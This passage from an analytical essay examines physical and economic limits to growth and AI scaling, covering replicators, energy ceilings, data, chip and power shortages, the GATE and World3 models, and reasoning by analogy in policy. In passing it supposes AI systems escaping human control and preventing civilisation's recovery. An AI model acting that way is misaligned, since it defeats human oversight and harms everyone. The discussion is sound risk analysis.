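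People who expect the opposite also use the same ceiling. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's numbers to support the view that future growth rates will be close to zero. One can also accept that our era is unusual without thinking it is especially dangerous. Karnofsky says that nothing in the growth charts suggests a collapse, and that he includes the possibility because of separate evidence about nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

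### Technology moves the limits

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler borrowed the title "The Limits to Growth" for a chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986). He agreed that exponential growth must eventually stop, but argued that the laws of nature set the final limits, which lie far beyond those of the ores and fuels then in use. What counts as a resource depends on what people know how to use, and the solar system contains vastly more matter and energy than people use on Earth. To exploit it quickly, they would need machines that build more machines. Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular devices that nobody has yet built, which would build products atom by atom, including copies of themselves.

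Elsewhere in the book, Drexler imagines a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the earth. They remain harmless in this example because they would run out of chemicals long before then. In "Engines of Destruction", the chapter after the one on limits, he warns that replicators able to feed on ordinary living matter might consume the biosphere, a scenario that became known as the "gray goo" problem.

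The ability to make copies from common materials would both cure scarcity and create the danger. A machine that needed a rare, purified feedstock would be safer but would do less to relieve a shortage. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-living replicators, because fixed factories could make the same products. If they are right, careful design can provide much of the benefit without this particular risk, though somebody could still build the dangerous version on purpose.

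More recent work gives the same role to AI and robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describe three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories that build robots and more factories double in number about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. These estimates are rough extrapolations from existing production times, learning curves and the growth of living things, and assume that AI can already do all the necessary thinking.

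Physical limits would allow energy use to grow far beyond its current level. It could grow about 600-fold before waste heat alone warmed the earth by 7 degrees. That is a little over nine doublings, which would take about 280 years at 2.3 percent annual growth, or about nine years if all energy use doubled every year. If robots started with a thousandth of the world's energy and doubled their use every year, they would need about ten years more. Mines, power lines and permits could slow them long before waste heat did.

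Faster growth also leaves less time to notice a mistake. Energy use takes about 26 years to rise from the 7-degree ceiling to the 12-degree one at 2.3 percent annual growth, but less than eleven months if it doubles every year.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, make a similar calculation with slower growth. If energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the earth would reach the boiling point in 67 years. The deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use, would last about 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, but only 147 years at 15 percent growth. This calculation uses the same method as the exponential index of 1972, but with a much larger stock.

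However, 15 percent is the recent growth rate of data centres, and Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy the world uses. Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, which is less than 2 of the 633 exajoules of total energy. If only their use grew by 15 percent a year, boiling would be about 105 years away instead of 67. In the paper's simulation, fusion meets demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, decades after the heat would have killed everyone. Nachtrieb and Smith name several things that might slow AI much earlier, including expensive electricity and a shortage of training text. They regard collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step if AI's demand keeps growing, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

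Leaving the earth would delay the limits to growth but not remove them. A civilisation that fills a sphere of space and grows at a rate *r* has to push its edge outward at *r*/3 times the radius. The edge would have to move at the speed of light once the radius reached 20 light-years at 15 percent annual growth, or 150 light-years at 2 percent growth. Murphy, Murphy and colleagues (2021), in *Modernity is incompatible with planetary limits*, doubt that people will get anywhere near this. In their scale model, the Sun is a chickpea, the earth is a barely visible speck a metre away, and the farthest anyone has travelled is 2.5 millimetres. The distances involved are a good reason not to count on space to solve problems in the next few decades, but they are less convincing as an argument about what robots could do over several centuries.

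Abbot and Malani also argue that strict limits on growth would carry existential risks of their own, because a richer world can spend more on dealing with pandemics, asteroids and artificial general intelligence. The argument clearly holds for asteroids, since wealth pays for telescopes without making an impact more likely. With AI, the investment that makes the world richer may also create the danger, so the net effect depends on whether safeguards improve faster than capabilities. The physical limits on growth would not prevent this danger, since an AI system could do catastrophic harm with far less than 600 times today's energy.

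### Depletion makes recovery harder

Whether a catastrophe that killed most people would be existential depends on whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild, which World3 can't show. The argument that rebuilding might fail has four steps:

1. The first industrial societies relied on coal that miners could dig with simple tools.
2. People have since used up much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach, and extracting the rest takes industrial equipment.
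3. Survivors without that equipment couldn't get at the fuel, and without the fuel they couldn't make the equipment.
4. They might therefore never industrialise again, and a catastrophe that left millions alive would still have destroyed most of humanity's prospects.

Murphy and colleagues support the second step in general terms. They call fossil fuels a one-time inheritance and estimate that people have probably used half of the conventional deposits worth extracting. But Nachtrieb and Smith list 20.8 trillion tons of remaining coal, more than 3,000 years' worth at the present rate of use. Neither figure measures how much survivors could reach with picks, shovels and simple pumps. Economists replied to the 1972 report that technology keeps creating new resources, but this doesn't answer the worry about survivors, because people who had lost modern mining technology couldn't extract the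 reserves it makes available.

Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist who wrote a handbook for rebuilding civilisation, *The Knowledge* (2014), argued in a 2015 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult but perhaps not impossible. Brazilian steelmakers use charcoal, and during the Second World War about a million vehicles ran on gas made from wood. Water and wind can drive machines and generators. Heat is harder to supply because making steel, glass, bricks and cement takes so much of it.

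Replacing coal with wood would take a great deal of land. According to the economic historian E. A. Wrigley, an acre of managed woodland yields roughly as much heat each year as one ton of coal. Britain mined about 15 million tons of coal in 1800 and about 60 million in 1850. Replacing the 1850 output would have required more woodland than Britain's entire area of some 57 million acres. A much smaller population, though, would have more forest per person and would not need to match Victorian Britain's energy use.

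Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, is more optimistic. In *The Precipice* (2020) he accepts that untouched deposits are getting harder to reach, but argues that survivors could use what people have already mined or exposed. One open-cast mine in Wyoming had about 1.7 billion tons of coal left, and American power stations kept about 100 million tons in stock. Roughly two tons of iron are in use for every person in the world. Metals in ruins are often purer than any ore, and survivors would know that engines and electricity are possible, which the first inventors did not.

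The coal in the Wyoming mine alone equals more than a century of British production at the 1800 rate. But the mine was producing about 100 million tons a year, and at that pace the coal would be gone by the mid-2030s. The coal is also useful only to people who live near it or can transport it, and an abandoned pit may flood. Ord's reply works much better for metals, which remain in the ruins, than for fuel, which people burn.

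William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, also thinks that recovery is likely. But in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he treats the loss of easily mined coal as one of the main reasons for doubt, and argues for leaving some in the ground as insurance. This precaution would require little extra from anyone who already wants to stop burning coal because of climate change.

We can't tell from history how likely recovery from a collapse would be, because industrialisation has begun only once without an example to follow, and coal was available then. A lack of coal might also delay recovery without preventing it. Ord estimates the risk of extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so if a second industrial revolution were delayed by 2,000 years, the added natural risk would be about 0.2 percent. A long delay would also leave more time for wars and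 for knowledge to be lost.

The argument that depleted resources would make recovery harder applies most directly to nuclear war and pandemics, which could destroy industry but leave survivors who could try to rebuild it. If people lost control of AI systems that kept running, those systems could prevent any rebuilding, however much coal was left.

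## Data, chips and power as limits on AI progress

Shortages of particular inputs could slow AI much sooner than the limits set by waste heat and the size of the galaxy, which are too distant to slow it in the next decade or two. AI developers have improved their systems largely by using exponentially more text, chips, electricity and money, and many people infer that AI's capabilities, and therefore its dangers, will level off as these run short. This argument has already been partly tested for text.

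### Running out of text

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers call this stage pre-training and measure the text in tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when the largest training run would need all the useful public text. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The figures here come from the paper's 2024 revision.

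"Will We Run Out of Data?" estimates the stock of text on the indexed web by assuming 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Simulating the uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. The paper estimates that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is worth training on, but that training on the same text several times is equivalent to having three to five times as much. These two corrections roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

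The largest datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If *D* is the dataset now, *G* the yearly growth factor and *S* the effective stock, the largest dataset equals the stock after

*y* = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln *G*

years. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, this is 4.2 years, or 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection from computing power. Training a model takes about 6 operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number), and it uses computing power most efficiently with about 20 tokens per parameter. The most efficient dataset size therefore grows with the square root of the computation, so four times the computation calls for twice the text. If computation quadruples every year, the stock of text lasts until about 2029. Their combined forecast for when the stock runs out had a median of 2028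 and a range from 2026 to 2032.

As with chromium, the size of the stock matters less than the growth rate of demand. Doubling the stock of text would delay its exhaustion by about nine and a half months. Adding private messages and closed social media would delay it by a year and a half, but would greatly harm privacy. Web text grows by only 3 percent a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). If demand keeps growing at its historical rate, a year's new text would delay exhaustion by twelve days.

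The 2022 version of the paper forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026. Fortune (2024) attributes the later date partly to developers making better use of the text they had, including training on it repeatedly. The definition of the stock also changed, because well-filtered web text had turned out to work as well as books and other curated sources.

Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably get around the data shortage. People often repeat the dates without that qualification, much as they repeated the mineral indices of 1972 without theirs. Data Stewards, for example, cites the 2026–2032 range from an AI Index report and suggests that AI "may be running on finite fuel".

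### Data as a fossil fuel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the fuel comparison famous in a talk at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024. He spoke of "peak data" and said that "we have but one internet", The Decoder reported. Soon afterwards, Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted all human knowledge "basically last year", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. But the largest dataset that Villalobos and colleagues listed, at 15 trillion tokens, was only about 4 percent of the effective stock they estimated. Musk's claim is plausible only for the best text, or if some developers had used far more than they disclosed.

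Training a model on text does not use up the text as burning uses up coal, but the model eventually runs out of new information to extract from it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrank quickly. Next year's model can still use all the text that this year's model used, so the comparison with fossil fuels supports a plateau in this one input, rather than the eventual decline seen in an oil field's output.

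Sutskever himself expected progress to continue by other means. He named AI agents, synthetic data (text that AI systems write) and more computation when a model is in use.

### What developers did instead

The largest change has been in reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing a piece of software, a program scores the attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. The model produces its own training material as long as a program can score its attempts. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to using more computation for reinforcement learning. AI systems kept improving quickly through 2026.

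An article in IEEE Spectrum argues that the bottleneck has moved from data to building good environments for models to practise in. This resembles the technology runs of World3, in which removing one limit exposed the next. However, engineers can build more environments, so this limit is less fixed than the supply of internet data.

Synthetic text is plentiful. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, three times the largest dataset of the time. The difficulty is quality, because models that train repeatedly on their own output lose the variety of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces this problem. Synthetic data works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check the answer, but its value is less clear for a legal argument or a business plan.

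An AI model can also spend longer on each problem. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for an Epoch AI economic model, estimates that 10 to 100 times more computation during use can replace a tenfold increase in training computation. Most single techniques for using more computation this way stop helping after a 10- to 100-fold increase, so they can't replace training indefinitely.

Developers can also get more from each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tested training with only 200 million tokens but no limit on computation. The researchers combined the answers of several models, among other changes, and estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. At their historical growth rate, datasets take almost two years to grow that much. However, the experiment used about 1/75,000 as much text as the largest datasets of 2024, and the paper's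 claim that the gain would persist at larger scales is an extrapolation.

Data may become a harder limit once AI systems reach human level. Many current methods draw on experts' knowledge, by paying them for worked examples or having AI systems reproduce software that people wrote. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that people can't supply data above human level, so AI systems would have to produce better data than any person could. Forethought expects this to slow a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, but not to prevent it.

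The largest datasets may still approach the stock of public text, as forecast, but the inference that this would halt progress looks much weaker than it did in 2024.

### Shortages and fixed stocks

Even the stock of text isn't strictly fixed, because people can be paid to write more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This would be a very inefficient way to obtain text, but it sets an upper limit on the cost of scarcity.

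Chips, memory and electricity are flows from factories and power stations. When demand exceeds supply, prices rise, buyers wait, and producers have a reason to expand. Expansion can be slow because a chip factory takes roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, according to *GATE*, and needs specialised machines that few companies make. From late 2025, memory prices rose steeply as manufacturers shifted production to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Buyers of phones and ordinary computers bore much of that cost because AI companies could outbid them.

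Electricity is scarce mainly in particular places. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would more than double their electricity use by 2030, to just under 3 percent of the world total. But connecting a very large data centre to the grid may require new transmission lines, which take years to plan and build. Some developers have installed gas turbines on site instead of waiting.

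How soon total electricity supply becomes a problem depends on the growth rate. Data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world did in 2024 after about 30 years if their use grew by 15 percent a year, or after six years if it doubled every year.

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. They put the limit at about 2 × 10^29 operations for electricity, 9 × 10^29 for chip production, 2 × 10^30 for data (including images and video) and 3 × 10^31 for delays in moving information between chips. The lowest figure is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that physical inputs could support the recent growth in training computation until about the end of the decade.

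Money may run short sooner. Computation for pre-training has grown about fourfold a year, while *GATE* assumes that the computation a dollar buys grows by 27.5 percent a year. Sustaining the fourfold growth would then require spending to more than triple every year. AI investment would have had to grow 50-fold from its early 2025 level to reach 10 percent of world output, and at this rate it would do so in about three and a half years. Companies can delay the problem only for a while by concentrating their chips on fewer training runs or making those runs longer.

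Investors could also lose patience well before that. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the latest edition of Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, which finds that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". This kind of financial limit depends on expectations, so it could ease after a single profitable product or tighten suddenly after a market crash.

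### Doing more with the same inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability developers get from a given amount of computation. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that it improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to 6.3. Multiplying computation by this efficiency gives effective compute. The table shows how much effective compute grows each year when computation quadruples annually and when computation stays constant.

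| Efficiency gain (factor a year) | Growth of effective compute, computation quadrupling | Growth of effective compute, computation constant | Share of progress that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 5 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 57 |

The last column compares growth on a logarithmic scale, which suits AI because capabilities tend to improve each time computation multiplies. Freezing all computation would slow progress by 60 percent on the central estimate and nearly stop it on the low estimate.

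The last column may also be too optimistic. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need computation, so a freeze would probably slow efficiency gains as well. Some improvements may help only large models. Algorithmic efficiency also resembles *h*, the economists' measure of technical progress, because researchers infer both from growth that measured inputs don't explain. Better training data, for instance, can be mistaken for a better algorithm. Nobody knows how much of the gain reduces the need for text as well as computation.

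Efficiency must have limits too, but *GATE* allows a maximum improvement over 2025 of anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times. If efficiency improved 2.5 times a year, developers would reach the lower limit in about four years and the upper limit in about twenty. One argument for this range compares AI training with the computation in a human brain over thirty years. Another is based on the assumption that the progress of the past decade could happen again.

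### The GATE model

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) combines many of these inputs in a model of the world economy. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 as an integrated assessment model, a type that joins a technical model to an economic one and is best known from climate economics.

In GATE, investment buys chips and research. Better chip designs improve only new chips, while better software makes every installed chip more effective. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks and run more "digital workers" on each one. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips and research. This is a positive feedback loop like the one through industrial capital in World3.

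The share of tasks that AI can do rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute, between a starting level and the level at which AI can do every task. If the second level is 10,000 times the first, each tenfold increase automates a quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Users choose both levels, and there is little evidence for either.

Several things restrain growth. Costs rise more than proportionally when the economy adds chips faster, and 30 percent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Hardware and software each improve more slowly as they approach their maximum, with the rate of improvement halved by the time they are halfway there in powers of ten. Heat also limits total computation to what the best possible conventional chips could do with 1 percent of the sunlight reaching the earth. That much sunlight provides about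 80 times the energy people use now, so the limit has little effect in the early decades.

The most important restraint is the work AI can't yet do. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share *f* of tasks, and people stay in the remaining ones, the economy's effective labour can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − *f*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is a negative number that measures how badly the economy needs every task. GATE's default is −0.65, which is equivalent to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. The formula gives these ceilings:

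| Share of tasks automated (%) | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.65 | *ρ* = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 32 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 410 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 100,000 | 35 | 1.6 |

With *ρ* at −5, automating 90 percent of tasks would raise effective labour by at most 60 percent. Whatever the value of *ρ*, this ceiling disappears once AI can do every task, which the model assumes will eventually happen, so a more negative *ρ* mostly postpones the acceleration.

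With default settings, GATE projects $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025 and 23 percent growth in the world economy in 2027. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* treated the growth figure with disbelief. GATE's developers also doubt it, and *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) calls it extremely unlikely. The paper adds three restraints to the model: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers can't change tasks. The simulated economy still grew by 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks. Investor uncertainty reduced initial investment substantially, while limiting what companies capture barely changed it. Together, these two restraints cut initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output.

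Real investment was far below $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho compare that figure with the $500 billion that OpenAI's Stargate project had promised, and count the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They accept that it could equally mean investors can see something GATE leaves out. Since investment drives automation in the model, an error of this size makes its dates hard to trust. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's launch announcement, advises against reading the results as precise predictions. In a later post about trying to have AI systems rebuild the model, Epoch AI described it as having over forty parameters, and add-ons that can make it "especially unstable".

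GATE can't show whether AI will run short of inputs, because it leaves out data and has no separate limit on electricity. By default, land and natural resources contribute nothing to output in GATE, whereas Nordhaus gave each a share of 0.1. World3 has the opposite bias, since its assumptions guarantee that growth will eventually reach a limit.

In the default version of GATE, a single planner with perfect foresight makes the investment decisions, while World3's investors never look ahead. GATE also has no equivalent of World3's pollution. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of limits but noted that it omits harms such as political instability and losing control of weapons or biohazards. He thought that slowing AI development might benefit society because of these harms. Without them, growth in GATE can slow but can't damage the conditions it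 depends on, so the model has no mechanism for overshoot and collapse.

### Data centres in World3

Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model for Examining the Impact*, added AI to the 2004 version of World3. They assigned a share of industrial output to AI and converted that spending into pollution from carbon emissions and electronic waste. In their model, pollution per unit of spending falls over time as computing becomes more efficient. They added this pollution to the existing flows from industry and farming, and left everything else as it was in the business as usual (BAU) scenario.

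| Year | Persistent pollution, compared with BAU (%) | Ecological footprint, compared with BAU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| 2040 | +3.8 | +8.4 |
| 2060 | +21.7 | +7.1 |
| 2080 | +37.3 | +3.8 |
| 2100 | +45.4 | +10.7 |

Pollution peaks later and only 4 percent higher. The 45 percent difference in 2100 looks more dramatic because both stocks have by then been falling for decades at different rates.

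Adding a source of pollution to the model could hardly reduce pollution, so the direction of the result follows from the design. AI in this version doesn't use up metals, compete for capital or make anyone more productive, and any of these effects might matter more than its pollution. The same test would be more revealing in BAU2, where pollution causes the collapse, than in BAU, where resource depletion ends growth. Guliyeva and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and warn that their figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. The work shows that researchers can add data centres to World3, but it provides no estimate of how much AI contributes to a global collapse.

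### What input limits imply for AI risk

Input limits mainly affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. Suppose a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and that computation either keeps quadrupling every year or stops growing after two years.

| Efficiency gain (factor a year) | Years needed if computation keeps growing | Years needed if it stops growing after two years |
|---|---|---|
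| 1.3 | 5.7 | 28 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

The delay could be seven months or more than twenty years, depending on a number researchers know only roughly. A complete freeze is also an extreme assumption, since shortages of chips or power would normally slow growth without stopping it. People who expect scarcity to provide decades of safety therefore need evidence both that inputs are scarce and that algorithmic progress is slow or will soon end.

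These limits are much less useful for estimating how bad the harm could be. In World3, industrial output falls when resources run short, but AI developers would still have their existing models and chips if computing power stopped growing. They can copy a trained model at almost no cost, although each copy needs chips to run on. A chip shortage could restrict how many copies run at once, which would matter if the danger came from very large numbers of AI systems acting together. It would offer little protection if a few copies were capable of causing a catastrophe.

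Efficiency gains also make existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce. If efficiency grows 2.5 times a year and the better methods spread, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $10 million in five years. More groups could then afford a dangerous capability even if the largest training runs had stopped growing.

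## What makes an analogy a good argument

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and concludes that a less familiar one, the target, will share some further feature with it. One such argument concludes that society will pass a safe level of AI capability before noticing, and another that warnings about AI will prove as wrong as many people think the 1972 report was. No figures exist for checking either conclusion, whereas a forecast that AI will run short of chips or text can be checked against figures for chips and text.

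### Four uses of an analogy

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* discusses his argument as applied to Mars. How good the comparison between Earth and Mars has to be depends on what it is used for.

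A teacher might explain the seasons on Mars by comparing it to the earth, which also has a tilted axis. The analogy only has to make the tilt easier to understand, because astronomers already know about it from observation. Comparing a mineral reserve to a bathtub is also just a way of explaining, and nobody treats the comparison as evidence about copper.

An analogy used to suggest a hypothesis, such as that microbes live on Mars, must rest on similarities that make the idea worth testing. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He proposed a test, writing "Let the experiment be made," so it didn't matter that he couldn't explain why this thirteenth property should go with the other twelve.

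A prediction has to be believable before anyone tests it. To predict life on Mars, for example, one needs a reason to think that whatever produced life on Earth also operated there. Arguments about catastrophe usually have to meet this standard because nobody can test them first.

Recommending a policy requires both a prediction and evidence about what the policy would do. Whether space agencies should sterilise the probes they send to Mars depends on the chance that something lives there, how well sterilising works and what it costs. A cheap precaution against a terrible outcome can make sense even if that outcome is unlikely, but an expensive policy that rests on one historical comparison is much harder to justify.

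### Which similarities matter

The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced useful terms for describing analogies in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse built on them in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, here Earth and Mars, such as their orbits and moons. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as Mars's much colder climate and very thin air. The neutral analogy consists of everything about the source that might or might not be true of the target, such as the presence of life. Someone arguing by analogy tries to show that a property in the neutral analogy belongs in the positive analogy.

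Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is a poor way to judge an analogy. Our moon also travels around the sun, turns on an axis and gets plenty of sunlight, but it is lifeless. Reid's similarities are weak evidence of life because they have little to do with why the earth has it. Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature being inferred, and that the two cases not differ in anything essential to that connection. Her causal rule is too strict for hypotheses, since it would have excluded Franklin's guess about lightning, but a prediction that can't be tested is hard to defend without it.

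The psychologist Gentner (1983) proposed in *Structure-Mapping* that analogies match relations rather than features, and that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. For example, sunlight warms the ground on Earth, the warmth keeps water liquid, and liquid water makes the chemistry of life possible. A planet that shared this chain would be a better comparison than one that had only the same size and colour. This is why it can be reasonable to compare World3 with AI, even though a language model looks nothing like the industry World3 represents.

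Gentner's theory mainly describes how people think, and a well-connected match can still mislead. A measure of how well two structures match doesn't show whether a shared cause promotes the outcome or prevents it. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might have had simple life too. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more completely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so the ancient planet is the more likely home for microbes.

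The philosopher Paul Bartha gave the most useful statement of the requirements in 2010. First, the argument has to state a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. Second, there has to be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. How much a difference matters depends on the conclusion. For Mars, the stated connection might be that life needs liquid water. The cold and the thin air then count heavily against life on the surface today, but much less against life deep underground, where it may be warmer.

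John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks whether an analogy is good depends on particular facts about the things compared. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that the moon had mountains, because mountaintops on Earth catch the morning sun first. The inference was sound because light travels and casts shadows in the same way in both places. Norton's view offers little help when nobody knows what the shared facts are, as is usual with future technology. But it does suggest testing a promising analogy by finding out whether the cause it points to exists in the target case.

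### How policymakers choose the wrong case

People in government seldom reason this carefully. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders used history to decide on war in Vietnam. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, applies his work to the Obama administration's comparison of Afghanistan with Vietnam. She writes that decision makers tend to choose cases that resemble the present on the surface and cases that come easily to mind. Neither habit has much to do with whether the same causes are at work.

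The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May tried to correct such habits in *Thinking in Time* (1986). *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises their methods. They advised officials to first separate what they know about a situation from what is unclear and what they presume. When somebody brings up a historical case, officials should list its similarities to the present and its differences from it. May wanted at least three of each before the discussion moved on. Officials should also ask what new evidence would change their minds. Neustadt and May called this Alexander's question, after Russell Alexander, a doctor on the committee that advised the American government about swine flu in 1976.

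That winter, a new influenza virus infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, the worst in living memory. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, nobody at the committee's March meeting thought the new virus would be as deadly as the 1918 virus, but the news media speculated widely about that possibility. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recall that the Center for Disease Control compared the danger with the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and deliberately played down 1918. A member of the health secretary's staff then raised 1918 in a memo to the White House.

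In 1976, President Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report to the next administration, says that more than 40 million people received the vaccine and the disease never reappeared. Officials stopped the vaccinations that December because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, seemed more common than usual among people who had received the vaccine.

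The comparison with 1918 relied on the fact that the two viruses were related, which did not establish that the new one would spread or kill as the old one had. The decision to prepare is easier to defend. Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control at the time, and Millar still thought it right to risk overreacting when lives were at stake. The budget was only $137 million, and the milder pandemics were reason enough to make a vaccine. Vaccinating tens of millions of people that autumn is harder to defend, because the virus had shown no sign of spreading. One committee member had wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead, which would have left time to consider Alexander's question.

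Like any count, May's rule of three doesn't measure relevance, and three irrelevant likenesses are no better than one. Being willing to drop a comparison matters more. Neustadt and May admired how President Kennedy's advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis. The advisers considered comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but discarded them as uninformative. They kept a comparison with Pearl Harbor because its moral point about surprise attacks didn't depend on the details.

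### Nuclear weapons as the familiar case

Writers on AI governance often draw lessons from nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to monitor and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. Writers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to identify failed policies to avoid, and to make ambitious proposals respectable, because statesmen once took similar ones seriously.

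Analogies that supply concepts or widen the range of proposals only explain or suggest, so they need little similarity between the cases. Some warnings depend on a difference. Inspectors can track uranium because it is a physical material, but software isn't, so the same inspections won't work. Hatz is right that such lessons don't require the two technologies to be alike. Other warnings depend on a similarity. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Anyone who concludes that rivals will reject a similar plan for AI is making a prediction and has to show that they would have the same motive. There has also been only one nuclear age, so we can't compare it with another to learn which of its features mattered.

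Some reasons people give for choosing the nuclear case have little to do with causes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers three reasons for relying mainly on nuclear arms control: the stakes are comparable, rivals have a long record of making verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. The long record is a good reason. Researchers' familiarity with deterrence makes the argument easier to follow but no more likely to be true, and Khong warned about the habit of choosing analogies because they are familiar. The paper also says that adding other comparisons would fragment its argument, but another case might have shown whether the lessons hold beyond nuclear weapons.

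*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) bases its comparison of AI and nuclear technology on their consequences rather than their physics, since either could do irreversible harm. It also acknowledges that fission needs rare materials, while AI models spread easily once someone releases them. Comparable harm is a reason to take both dangers seriously, but it can't show that a method of controlling one will work for the other, because control depends on how a technology spreads.

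### MIRI's six criteria

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AGI, asked Jonah Sinick to study how well policymakers had handled comparable problems in the past. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* first lists six features that would make a historical case informative, then comments on each case without scoring it. The table condenses its comments on two of the cases.

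| Feature expected of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| The threat comes at a somewhat unpredictable time | Yes | No: the disease was thousands of years old |
| The world has very little experience of it | Partly: new in scale, not in kind | Partly: some countries had already eliminated the disease |
| A good outcome may require difficult global coordination | Partly: the coordination was national | Partly: global, but of a different kind |
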